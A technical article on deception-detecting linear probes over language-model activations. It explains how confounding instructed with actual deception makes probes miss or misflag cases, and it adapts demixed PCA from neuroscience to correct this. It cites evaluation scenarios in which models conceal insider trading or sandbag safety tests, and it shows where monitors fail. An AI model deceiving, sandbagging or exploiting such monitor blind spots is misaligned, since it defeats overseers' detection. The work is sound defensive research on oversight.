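# Separating task variables in model activations to build internal monitors

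## Linear monitors of model activations and why confounded variables trouble them

A linear monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and checks for a property such as deception. It takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text, and raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold. Safety researchers want such monitors partly because a model's written output can mislead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that even the chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before its answer, does not always match the reasoning behind the answer.

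Linear monitors also need little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built monitors to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. These performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task with roughly a millionth of the computation, because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 abstract, reports that such monitors and ordinary text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to run both.

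A weighted sum fitted to deceptive and honest examples will pick up any difference between them. If the two sets also differ in some other respect, the sum may detect that difference instead of deception. Neuroscientists who record from many brain cells at once have a related problem and have developed methods for it.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta used in much of the research on monitors, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update, drawing partly on the vectors at earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual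 stream. The vector at one token after one layer is an *activation*.

A response of $S$ tokens therefore gives a table of $S$ rows and $D$ columns at each layer, with one activation per row. The token's identity, its position, the topic, the tone and the instructions at the top of the conversation can all affect the 8,192 numbers in each row, since later layers may need any of this information to predict the next token.

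### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe gives every entry of an activation $a$ a weight and adds up the result:

$$s(a) = \theta \cdot a + b$$

The weights $\theta$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. To find $\theta$, a researcher collects activations with known labels, say $y=1$ for deceptive and $y=0$ for honest.

Logistic regression turns each score into a probability, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and chooses the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. In practice it minimises

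$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. When activations have more entries than the researcher has examples, as they often do, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which one the monitor uses.

A cruder method, the *difference of class means*, skips the optimisation and subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one: $\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. It ignores how activations spread out within each class, so a direction that varies a lot for unrelated reasons can dominate the score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe the usual correction, linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+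 - \mu_-)$, and so gives noisy directions less weight. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares all three methods as detectors of truth. They can give different directions, but all are fitted to the labels as given.

A response has many tokens, but the monitor needs a single score for it. Monitors usually average the token scores, which for a linear probe is equivalent to scoring the average activation. They can also use the highest token score, the last token's score, or an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. An *attention probe* learns the weights from data. When McKenzie and colleagues compared these options, the attention probe and both kinds of average did best, and the last token did consistently badly. They attribute this to the evidence of high stakes often being spread over the whole conversation.

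### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Most papers report AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, a deception detector tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative cases that score above the threshold. Researchers typically run the probe on ordinary, harmless conversations, set the threshold so that 1% of them trigger the monitor, and report the share of real positives it catches.

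A probe can rank cases well and still miss most of those it should catch. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at a 1% false-positive rate their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, a monitor with the probe's rates would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that these probes suit a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

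### A deception probe as the running example

In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Later work took their probe as its starting point and tested it, and the probe is the example from here on.

In the recipe Natarajan and colleagues describe, the researcher takes a simple true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, and places it in two conversations as though the model had written it. In one, the statement follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." In the other, the word "deceptive" replaces "honest". The model processes both, and the researcher records the residual-stream activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. Leaving out those tokens cuts the statement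 off before the fact is complete, at a point like "The blue whale is the...", so the probe cannot use the sentence's truth or falsity. The researcher then uses logistic regression to train the probe to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

Later versions of the probe vary. In *Did you lie?*, for example, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) drop the last five words of each statement and train only on the five tokens before the cut, whereas Natarajan and colleagues use all the tokens before it.

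Although its training set was very artificial, the probe reportedly reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much richer material, including scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The detection rates at a fixed threshold call for more caution, because Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published figure only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The threshold should have been set so that 1% of ordinary responses exceed it, with each response scored by its average over tokens. The code instead pooled the individual token scores from all the responses and took their 99th percentile. With the corrected threshold, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROC figures, which do not depend on a threshold.

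The probe's performance depends mostly on the choice of instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of the probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model from Google, changing the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the selection of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the token selection for 0.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe captures an intention to deceive and not the content of particular statements. That may be right, but a probe that had learned to recognise something about the instructions themselves would presumably also depend heavily on them.

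### When the label and the instruction coincide

Every statement in the training set is true, and the two classes contain the same statements word for word. Only the instruction differs, so "deceptive" in this dataset just means "preceded by an instruction to pretend to be deceptive". The method assumes that this instruction puts the model into an internal state that also arises when it deceives for reasons of its own. The high AUROCs on insider trading are some evidence for this assumption, but the training data don't support it because they contain no case in which the instruction and the deception occur separately.

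Statisticians call two such variables *confounded*. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) criticize several lie-detection probes for the same problem. When they put true and false answers after the same prompt, the AUROC of their rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe dropped from 0.862 to 0.438.

Suppose, for example, that an instruction to lie shifts the activation by 3 units in one direction, and actual deception shifts it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. In training the two shifts always occur together, so the difference of class means is their sum. If the monitor scores a response by the dot product of this difference with the activation's shift from the honest average, deceptive training cases score $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ and honest ones score 0. A threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. But the monitor would flag an honest response given despite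 an instruction to lie, which scores 9, and miss a deceptive response given without one, which scores 1.

Logistic regression has the same problem. A probe that used only the deception direction would also classify every training case correctly, but the labels give no reason to choose it, and the penalty on large weights pushes the fit towards the larger shift. More data of the same kind would not help.

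Researchers train monitors on instructed deception mostly because natural examples are hard to find. Tyagi and Heimersheim expect developers to have plenty of examples of good behaviour and only a handful of verified bad ones. Instructing models to deceive produces as many positive examples as developers want, but it also introduces the confound.

### The same difficulty in neuroscience

In a typical experiment on decision-making, a monkey feels a vibration on its fingertip, waits a few seconds, feels another, and presses one of two buttons to report which was faster. Meanwhile, electrodes record neurons in its prefrontal cortex, a region involved in working memory and planning. A single neuron there may fire more for fast vibrations, more when the monkey is about to choose the left button, and steadily more as the trial goes on, regardless of the vibration or choice. Its firing rate alone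 therefore doesn't cleanly indicate the vibration speed, the upcoming choice, or the time elapsed.

The obvious remedy is to combine neurons, and the standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the population's activity varies most. It finds these directions regardless of why the activity varies, so its components can mix stimulus, decision and time just as the neurons do. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, a 2014 preprint, illustrates this problem and describes demixed PCA (dPCA), which uses the experimenter's knowledge of each trial to look for a separate readout of each variable.

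In the monkey experiment, the experimenter designs the trials and can arrange for both choices to occur with a given first vibration, so the vibration and the choice are not confounded in the data, even though they are mixed in the neurons. An analysis can undo mixing but not confounding. In a deception dataset built on the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, deception is confounded with the instruction to lie. Before demixing could start, someone would have to add honest responses given under an instruction to lie and deceptive responses given without one.

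In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that interpretability researchers already use PCA and similar techniques to summarise activations, and suggest that the field would benefit from methods that look for specified kinds of information. They name dPCA and *targeted dimensionality reduction*, a related family of methods that uses regression to find a direction for each task variable, and say these might identify "traits like deceit" in language models. Their paper is a survey and does not test this suggestion experimentally. They also warn that decoders in both neuroscience and interpretability can pick up features that merely correlate with the target.

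Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, also favour borrowing from neuroscience but are more guarded about how much remains to borrow. Many neuroscience tools exist to cope with noisy recordings from a small sample of cells, whereas an AI researcher can read every activation exactly and rerun the model at will. They think interpretability research may already have absorbed much of what is useful. This objection applies less to demixing than to, for example, a method for denoising spikes, because recording a signal perfectly does not separate the variables mixed in it.

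A limited search of preprints found no safety monitor built with dPCA or targeted dimensionality reduction, though it could easily have missed one. The nearest use of dPCA was in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025), which studied human speech by applying dPCA to a language model's vector representations of stories people told. It separated variance due to the passage of time in a story from variance due to the kind of story (retelling Cinderella or describing a routine), then tested whether the time component could distinguish the first half of entirely different stories from the second. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) analyses a model's residual stream with an approach drawn from neuroscience, but it uses ordinary PCA and an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Neither method separates one labelled variable from another.

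The open question is whether separating task variables in a model's activations would give monitors that respond to deception, or to awareness of being tested, but not to changes in format or instruction alone. Testing this directly would require a dataset in which these factors vary independently. Researchers would then need to fit a demixed readout and an ordinary logistic-regression probe to the same examples and compare them at a fixed false-positive rate on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

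## How demixed principal component analysis separates variables

Demixed PCA divides the recorded activity into one part for each labelled task variable, then searches for weighted sums of the neurons' activity that recover one part and exclude the others. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the current version and applied it to four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats.

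When a variable has only two values and the data have no time axis, demixed principal component analysis gives the same answer as an ordinary linear probe. A deception monitor that scores one averaged activation per response meets both conditions, so any improvement has to come from the training data.

### Splitting activity by factor

Take a single unit, which can be a neuron or one entry of a model's activation. Suppose the trials vary in two factors, $s$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1. In the vibration experiment, $s$ could be whether the first vibration was fast or slow, and $d$ which button the monkey chose. With $k$ numbering the repeated trials of each combination, *marginalization* writes the unit's activity as a sum:

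$$x_{sdk} = \bar{x} + \bar{x}_s + \bar{x}_d + \bar{x}_{sd} + \epsilon_{sdk}$$

The first term is the overall mean. The term $\bar{x}_s$ is the average of all trials with a given $s$, whatever their $d$, minus the overall mean, and $\bar{x}_d$ is defined the same way for $d$. The interaction $\bar{x}_{sd}$ is the average for a combination of $s$ and $d$ minus the first three terms, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between one trial and the average for its combination. Analysis of variance uses the same decomposition.

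For example, suppose a unit averages 7 when both factors are +1, 1 when only $s$ is, −1 when only $d$ is, and −3 when neither is. The overall mean is 1. Trials with $s=+1$ average 4, which is 3 above the mean, and trials with $d=+1$ average 3, which is 2 above it. Adding both effects to the mean gives 6, but the unit averages 7 when both factors are +1, so the interaction contributes +1.

Neural recordings also have a time axis, so each of the four terms above has a second version that varies with time. Kobak and colleagues merge the resulting eight terms into four groups. The *condition-independent* part depends on time alone. The stimulus part combines the constant effect of the stimulus with its interaction with time, and the decision and stimulus-decision interaction parts do the same for their own effects. They expect every component of neural activity to change over a trial, so they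 see little sense in separating a constant stimulus effect from a changing one. The language-model study of spoken stories, *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, groups its terms in the same way, with the kind of story in place of the stimulus.

Doing this for all $N$ units splits the whole data matrix $X$, which has one row per unit and one column per data point:

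$$X = \sum_\phi X_\phi + X_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for one of the groups. Every $X_\phi$ has the same size as $X$, with each data point replaced by the average for its group, so $X_s$ has one distinct column for each value of $s$. From here on, $X$ has the overall mean subtracted.

When the data are balanced, with the same number of trials for each combination of factors, the parts are uncorrelated and their covariance matrices add up to the covariance of the full data. This no longer holds when the numbers are unequal. In a toy example from Kobak and colleagues, two units have zero correlation when each of the four combinations has 10 data points. With 100 points in two of the combinations and 10 in the others, the correlation rises to 0.8, although neither unit's response to the factors has changed. They correct for this by computing everything from the averages and noise of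 each combination and weighting all combinations equally, regardless of how many trials each has.

### Fitting a decoder and an encoder

Ordinary PCA compresses the data $X$ into a few weighted sums, $DX$, and then rebuilds the data from them using the same directions. It chooses the directions that minimise the squared error, $\lVert X - D^\top D X \rVert^2$, without using the labels.

Demixed PCA changes the target and adds a second matrix. For each part $\phi$ it minimises

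$$L_\phi = \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

The rows of $D_\phi$ are *decoder axes*, the weights that read out the variable. The columns of $F_\phi$ are *encoder axes*, the directions along which activity moves when the variable changes. The total loss is a sum over the parts, and no two parts share a matrix, so each part can be fitted separately.

The decoder takes the full data $X$ as input, although the target is only $X_\phi$. A monitor is in the same position, because it receives a whole activation and has to extract one variable from it. For balanced data the loss separates into two terms that show what the fit is trading off:

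$$L_\phi = \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X_\phi \rVert^2 + \lVert F_\phi D_\phi (X - X_\phi) \rVert^2$$

The first grows when the decoder loses information about its own variable, and the second when other variables or noise leak through.

The solution is a form of linear regression in which the coefficient matrix has a limited rank, meaning that it can use only a few directions. Statisticians call it *reduced-rank regression*, and it takes three steps:

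1. Regress $X_\phi$ on $X$, which gives $A = X_\phi X^\top (XX^\top + \mu I)^{-1}$. The number $\mu$ sets a ridge penalty on large weights.
2. Run PCA on the predictions $AX$ and keep the first $q$ directions, $U_q$.
3. Set the encoder to $F_\phi = U_q$ and the decoder to $D_\phi = U_q^\top A$.

Demixed principal component analysis does not use an iterative search that could stop at a poor solution, and the first component stays the same no matter how many more the researcher extracts.

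Kobak and colleagues chose $\mu$ by repeatedly holding out one trial per neuron in each condition. The penalty made almost no difference to their results. They suspect this is because most of their neurons were recorded in separate sessions, so they could not estimate how noise is correlated between neurons. Language model researchers record all the entries of an activation together and often have fewer examples than entries, so the penalty could matter much more for them.

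### A worked example with two units

Imagine two units and no noise. Changing $s$ moves the activity along $(2,1)$, and changing $d$ moves it along $(1,3)$:

$$x = s\,(2,1) + d\,(1,3)$$

With one data point for each of the four combinations, the stimulus part $X_s$ contains $(2,1)$ twice and $(-2,-1)$ twice. The first step of the regression, without a penalty, gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.4 \\ 0.6 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

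Up to scale, the encoder for $s$ is $(2,1)$ and the decoder is $(0.6,-0.2)$. The decoder maps the effect of $s$ to $0.6\times2 - 0.2\times1 = 1$ and the effect of $d$ to $0.6\times1 - 0.2\times3 = 0$.

The table compares this decoder with two others. The first is the difference of class means computed from all four cases, which points along $(2,1)$. The second is a probe trained only on the two cases where $s$ and $d$ agree. Many weight vectors fit those two cases perfectly, and a slight penalty selects the shortest, $(3,4)/25$.

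| $s$ | $d$ | Activity | Demixed decoder | Difference of means | Probe trained where $s=d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (3, 4) | +1 | +10 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | +1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −4) | −1 | −10 | −1 |

The probe trained where $s=d$ classifies its training data perfectly but gives the wrong sign in both other cases. Its output depends mostly on $d$, which has the larger effect on these units. If $s$ is deception and $d$ is an instruction to deceive, this is the failure described earlier for probes trained on instructed deception.

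The difference of means fails for another reason. It is computed from all four combinations, and averaging over $d$ removes the effect of $d$ from the estimated direction. But when the monitor scores a new activation along $(2,1)$, that activation still contains the effect of $d$, which lies along $(1,3)$ and is not perpendicular to $(2,1)$. In the second row, the two contributions to the score are +5 and −5, so they cancel.

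The second unit shows why a decoder axis generally differs from an encoder axis. Its encoder entry is positive because its activity rises with $s$. Its decoder weight is negative because it responds mostly to $d$, and subtracting a little of its activity cancels the contribution of $d$ to the first unit. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a 2014 paper, describes an extreme case in brain imaging, in which a decoder can give substantial weight to a channel that is statistically independent of the process under study. Large weights in a deception probe therefore don't show which entries of the activation respond to deception, so a researcher should use the encoder to find them.

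The preprint *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* notes that the pseudo-inverse of the encoders approximates the decoders well. In the example the approximation is exact. The encoders $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$ form the columns of a matrix, and the rows of its inverse, $(0.6,-0.2)$ and $(-0.2,0.4)$, are the decoders for $s$ and $d$. If the two encoders were perpendicular, each decoder would point the same way as its encoder.

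Noise and penalties make the demixing less complete. With $\mu=20$, the decoder for $s$ in the example changes from $(0.6,-0.2)$ to $(0.2,0)$. Its output still has the correct sign in all four cases, but it now responds to $d$ half as strongly as to $s$. Independent noise with a variance of 5 in each unit would have the same effect. As the penalty grows, the decoder turns towards $(2,1)$, the difference of means. A demixed decoder fitted to noisy data should therefore still respond somewhat to the other variables, because cancelling them completely would add more error from noise than it removed.

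### Why a two-valued factor gives an ordinary ridge probe

In the example, $A$ was already the product of one column and one row. This holds for any two-valued factor in balanced crossed data without a time axis. Let $m$ be the average activity for $s=+1$, with the overall mean subtracted. The average for $s=-1$ is then $-m$. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the column of labels, one for each data point, every column of $X_s$ is $m$ times a label:

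$$X_s = m\,\mathbf{s}^\top$$

This matrix has rank one. Substituting it into the regression gives

$$A = m\,\mathbf{s}^\top X^\top (XX^\top + \mu I)^{-1} = m\,w^\top, \qquad w = (XX^\top + \mu I)^{-1} X\mathbf{s}$$

The vector $w$ is also the solution of a more familiar problem, which is to choose weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (s_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \mu \lVert w \rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression of the label on the activation. Since $A$ already has rank one, the second and third steps of the algorithm only divide it into two factors:

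$$F_s = \frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}, \qquad D_s = \lVert m\rVert\, w^\top$$

The dPCA decoder is a ridge-regression probe multiplied by a constant, and the encoder is the rescaled difference of class means. The constant doesn't change the AUROC or the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, because the threshold scales with it.

The labels of $d$ do not appear in $w$. The researcher needs them only to make sure that the data includes every combination. An ordinary ridge probe trained on the four cases in the table would also find $(0.6,-0.2)$ without using the labels of $d$. Logistic regression minimises a different loss and will not match exactly in general, but on these four cases, as its penalty shrinks to zero, it converges to the same direction.

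dPCA cannot separate $s$ and $d$ if they always agree in the data. Averaging over $d$ gives $(3,4)$ when $s=+1$, and averaging over $s$ gives $(3,4)$ when $d=+1$. The two parts are identical, so the algorithm would return the same axis for both variables.

If every combination is present but some have more examples than others, rebalanced dPCA is equivalent to a ridge probe that weights each example by one over the number of examples in its combination. Standard regression software can apply these weights.

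If researchers have one averaged activation per response and a yes-or-no label for deception, dPCA and an ordinary probe fitted to the same crossed examples should give almost the same results, and any small gap would come from the choice of loss or penalty. To test whether demixing helps monitors, researchers would therefore learn much more by comparing a probe trained on crossed examples with one trained on the usual confounded examples, which doesn't require dPCA.

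### What time and many-valued factors add

When the data include a time axis, the effect of a two-valued stimulus is a series of vectors $m(t)$, one for each time point, instead of a single vector $m$. These vectors can point in different directions, so the stimulus part can have a rank as high as the number of time points, and the algorithm has to select which directions to keep.

Suppose the effect of $s$ is $(1,0)$ in the first half of a trial and $(0,1)$ in the second. A probe trained on data pooled over the whole trial finds only the average direction, along $(1,1)$, whereas demixed PCA finds two axes, one for each half. If the effect is instead $(1,0)$ at first and $(-1,0)$ later, the pooled average is zero and the probe finds nothing, but demixed PCA still finds the axis. A monitor could use that axis only if it also received the half of the trial as input, because the sign of the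 score depends on it. Real neurons show this kind of change over time. In the vibration experiment, they represent the remembered frequency along a direction that rotates during the delay.

Unlike an ordinary probe, demixed PCA also produces separate components for the condition-independent activity. But an ordinary probe trained on all the time points still partly filters out this activity, because the activity contributes to $XX^\top$ and the regression gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

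A similar result holds for factors with more than two values. If prompts come in five formats, the format part can have a rank of up to four, and dPCA gives up to four axes. Each axis is still a weighted combination of ridge probes, one trained to recognise each format. This also holds with a time axis if there is a probe for every combination of format and time. dPCA adds a way to choose a few of these combinations, ranked by how much of the original activity they can reconstruct. This is useful for describing or removing the effect of format, but less obviously useful for a monitor that only has to give a yes-or-no answer about deception.

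### How the method compares with PCA, discriminant analysis and targeted dimensionality reduction

In the two-unit example, the first component of ordinary PCA lies roughly along $(0.53, 0.85)$ and captures 87% of the variance. It summarizes the data very well, but it cannot serve as a readout of either variable because about 28% of its variance comes from $s$ and 72% from $d$. Running PCA on $X_s$ alone does not help, because it returns $(2,1)$, the difference of means. Kobak and colleagues point out that projecting the full data onto the main axis of one part does not guarantee demixing. They closely approximate dPCA by taking ten such axes from each part and computing the pseudo-inverse of the whole set.

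Linear discriminant analysis is much closer to dPCA. It usually handles one set of classes, but one can apply it to each part in turn. If $C$ is the covariance of the full data and $C_\phi$ the covariance of one part, the discriminant axes are the leading eigenvectors of $C^{-1}C_\phi$, while the dPCA decoders are those of $C^{-1}C_\phi^2$. For a two-valued factor without a time axis, $C_\phi = mm^\top$. Squaring this matrix only rescales it, so the two methods give the same direction.

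When a variable has three or more values, discriminant analysis and dPCA can give different axes, because discriminant analysis is designed to recover which class a data point belongs to and dPCA is designed to recover the class's average activity. Suppose two stimuli evoke similar activity and a third evokes very different activity. Discriminant analysis spreads the three out evenly, whereas dPCA keeps the first two close together. Kobak and colleagues prefer dPCA because they want a faithful summary of the whole recording. A monitor doesn't need such a summary, and the discriminant axes are better for separating classes because they are designed to do so. In practice, the two methods gave very similar components on all four datasets that Kobak and colleagues analyzed. They attribute this partly to all the decisions being binary, which fits the derivation above, and partly to the even spacing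 of the stimuli.

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues introduced *targeted dimensionality reduction* in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). They showed two monkeys a field of moving coloured dots, with a cue indicating whether to report the motion or the colour, and recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons. To remove noise, they kept only the first 12 principal components. They then regressed the activity of each neuron or combined signal on four variables: the choice, the motion, the colour and the context given by the cue. Each variable's coefficients across all these units form a vector, and they finally made the four vectors perpendicular to one another.

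Because the regression predicts activity from the variables, these vectors are encoder axes. Making them perpendicular turns some of them into decoders, and the order determines which ones. In the two-unit example, the regression gives $(2,1)$ for $s$ and $(1,3)$ for $d$. If $s$ goes first, its axis stays at $(2,1)$, which mixes the variables, while the axis for $d$ becomes $(-1,2)$ and ignores $s$. If $d$ goes first, the axis for $s$ becomes $(1.5,-0.5)$, which is parallel to the dPCA decoder. When Kobak and colleagues ran the method on their own recordings, the order could matter a good deal, and they had to pick the best one for each dataset by hand. Even with the best order, the method's components mixed the variables more than dPCA's did.

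The perpendicularity step also works poorly when two variables have similar effects. In one of the two monkeys, the coefficients for colour and choice were strongly correlated. The step assigned their shared part to the choice axis, so the colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance.

Targeted dimensionality reduction has an advantage with messy data. Because it assumes that activity depends linearly on each variable, it can use continuous variables, such as the strength of the motion, and it works when some combinations of variable values are missing. However, it finds only one axis for each variable, and it gives wrong results if the relationship isn't linear.

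### Results on recordings from monkeys and rats

The vibration dataset contains 832 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. Six frequencies of the first vibration and two decisions make 12 conditions, and Kobak and colleagues used only correct trials. They measured how well each component was demixed with a *demixing index*, the share of the component's variance that comes from its largest part. The index is 1 when all the variance comes from one part, and it cannot fall below 0.25 when there are four parts. The first 15 dPCA components averaged 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the first 15 ordinary principal components and 0.55 for single neurons. The dPCA components also captured almost as much of the total variance as ordinary PCA. A pair of components from the regression method, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, captured only 22%.

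The index describes activity averaged over trials, so an index of 0.98 doesn't mean that one can read the variable reliably from a single trial, as a monitor must. Kobak and colleagues tested single-trial decoding on another dataset, in which monkeys judged whether two squares had appeared in the same place. They used the decision components as fixed decoders on held-out trials and classified 75% correctly, about the same as the best published result for those recordings. However, these trials came from the same conditions as the training data, so the result doesn't test the argument for demixing, which is about conditions that differ from those in training.

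In all four datasets, the condition-independent components, which change over time in the same way whatever the stimulus or decision, held between 65% and 90% of the signal variance (the variance left after subtracting an estimate of the noise). Some of this probably reflects a general increase in firing at certain points in the task, and Kobak and colleagues speculate that breathing, movement or attention may also contribute. An analysis that ranks directions by variance alone will therefore mostly capture changes over time that are unrelated to the stimulus or decision.

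The encoder axes of different variables were mostly close to perpendicular, although dPCA doesn't require this. Of 277 pairs of axes belonging to different parts, 38 (14%) were significantly non-orthogonal. Without the condition-independent axes, 8 of 53 pairs were. The test is sensitive enough that, with 832 neurons, a pair can count as non-orthogonal once the angle falls below about 83 degrees. The two encoders in the worked example are 45 degrees apart, which makes demixing look more valuable than it would be for a typical pair in these recordings. When two encoders are perpendicular and the data are crossed, even a readout along the difference of means is unaffected by the other variable. In a language model, the benefit of demixing depends on how much the directions for deception, instruction and format overlap.

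In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) review later recordings from several brain areas and repeatedly find the same pattern. They note that near-perpendicular axes are informative when they come from dPCA, but not when they come from ordinary PCA, which produces perpendicular axes from any data.

The meaning of the interaction components depends on which variables the experimenter chose as factors. In the experiment with the two squares, the factors were the position of the first square and whether the second matched it. These two factors determine the position of the second square, so neurons that simply responded to the second square produced strong interaction components. In the rat experiments, the animals smelled an odour and went to one of two water ports, and the interaction of odour and choice corresponded to the reward. Lying may have a similar structure.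 Whether a statement is a lie depends on both what the speaker believes and what the speaker says, so lying would be the interaction in a dataset with belief and statement as its factors.

### When demixing fails

Kobak and colleagues list several limits of the method, including that the factors must be discrete and that every combination of them must occur. One of their own datasets, in which rats sorted mixtures of two odours, did not meet the second condition. The rats made essentially no mistakes on the pure odours, so no trials paired a pure odour with the wrong port, and the researchers had to leave the pure odours out of the fit. Anyone studying deception could face the same problem if a model almost never lies unless instructed to.

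We can fill in a missing combination by assuming a model of the activity. Suppose the case $s=+1$, $d=-1$ is missing from the two-unit example. If the effects of $s$ and $d$ simply add, its activity must be $(3,4) + (-3,-4) - (-1,2) = (1,-2)$, which is correct. This works only because the example has no interaction, and we can't tell from the three available cases whether there is one. If both mixed cases are missing, we can't recover them even by assuming that the effects add.

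The method also needs enough units. Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons for satisfactory demixing, and they expect more factors to require more neurons because the number of interaction terms grows exponentially. A language model activation with 8,192 entries is well above 100, but the number of conditions is a greater obstacle. Five two-valued factors make 32 combinations, and the researcher needs examples of each.

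Finally, the variables may not be linearly separable. If $s$ and $d$ both moved the activity along $(2,1)$, no set of weights could respond to one and ignore the other. If their directions nearly coincide, the variables can still be separated, but only with large weights that amplify noise. For example, if $s$ acts along $(2,1)$ and $d$ along $(2,1.1)$, the demixed decoder for $s$ is $(5.5,-10)$. Its weights are about 18 times as large as those in the original example, so it amplifies independent noise in the units by the same factor. A penalty would shrink the weights, but the decoder would then respond partly to $d$.

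### Model-based successors

Later methods find several axes per variable, as dPCA does, but use the regression model of targeted dimensionality reduction. In *Model-based targeted dimensionality reduction for neuronal population data*, Aoi and Pillow (2018) describe each trial's activity as a sum of effects, one for each task variable, and estimate the number of dimensions of each effect from the data. Their method doesn't require every neuron to have been active in every combination of conditions. In simulations with two binary variables, it recovered the true subspaces more accurately than dPCA except at the lowest noise level, where the two performed about equally. But the simulated data followed the assumptions of their model, which presumably favoured it.

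*Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) applied the method to the recordings from the coloured-dots experiment. Every task variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in one monkey, so the original analysis had missed part of the information by using a single axis for each variable. Bayones and colleagues also describe generalized multilinear models, which can include continuous behaviour and the history of previous trials, and sparse component analysis, which searches for briefly active patterns without using task labels.

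The regression-based successors handle data with gaps better than dPCA does, which makes them attractive for language models, where some combinations of variables are hard to elicit. They still need some examples in which the model deceives without being instructed to, or is instructed to deceive and does not.

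## Applying the decomposition to a transformer's activations

To apply the decomposition to a language model, a researcher has to decide what counts as a trial, a stimulus, a decision and a moment in time. Most of these have fairly natural counterparts.

| Neural recording | Language model | Example in a deception dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One entry of the activation at a chosen layer | One of the 8,192 numbers in Llama 3.3 70B |
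| Trial | One prompt and the response to it | One transcript |
| Stimulus | Content of the prompt | Whether it includes an instruction to lie |
| Decision | Answer or action in the response | Whether the response is deceptive |
| Time | Token position or conversation turn | The last token of the prompt |

Token position resembles time because, in the models behind current chatbots, an activation depends on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

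Layer depth is a separate axis because each token has an activation at every layer, but activations at different layers are hard to compare. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) fed random tokens to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The average activation was about 110 times as long after the final layer as before the first, and the starting activations were nearly perpendicular to those in every later layer. An average over layers would mostly reflect the last few, so it makes more sense to fit each layer separately and choose among them using held-out data.

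### Separating position from context

Song and Zhong also published the nearest existing decomposition. They took about 6,400 sequences of text, most of them 512 tokens long, and wrote the activation of sequence $c$ at position $t$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

The first term is the overall mean. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all sequences at position $t$, minus the overall mean. The context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in sequence $c$, minus the overall mean. The residual is what remains.

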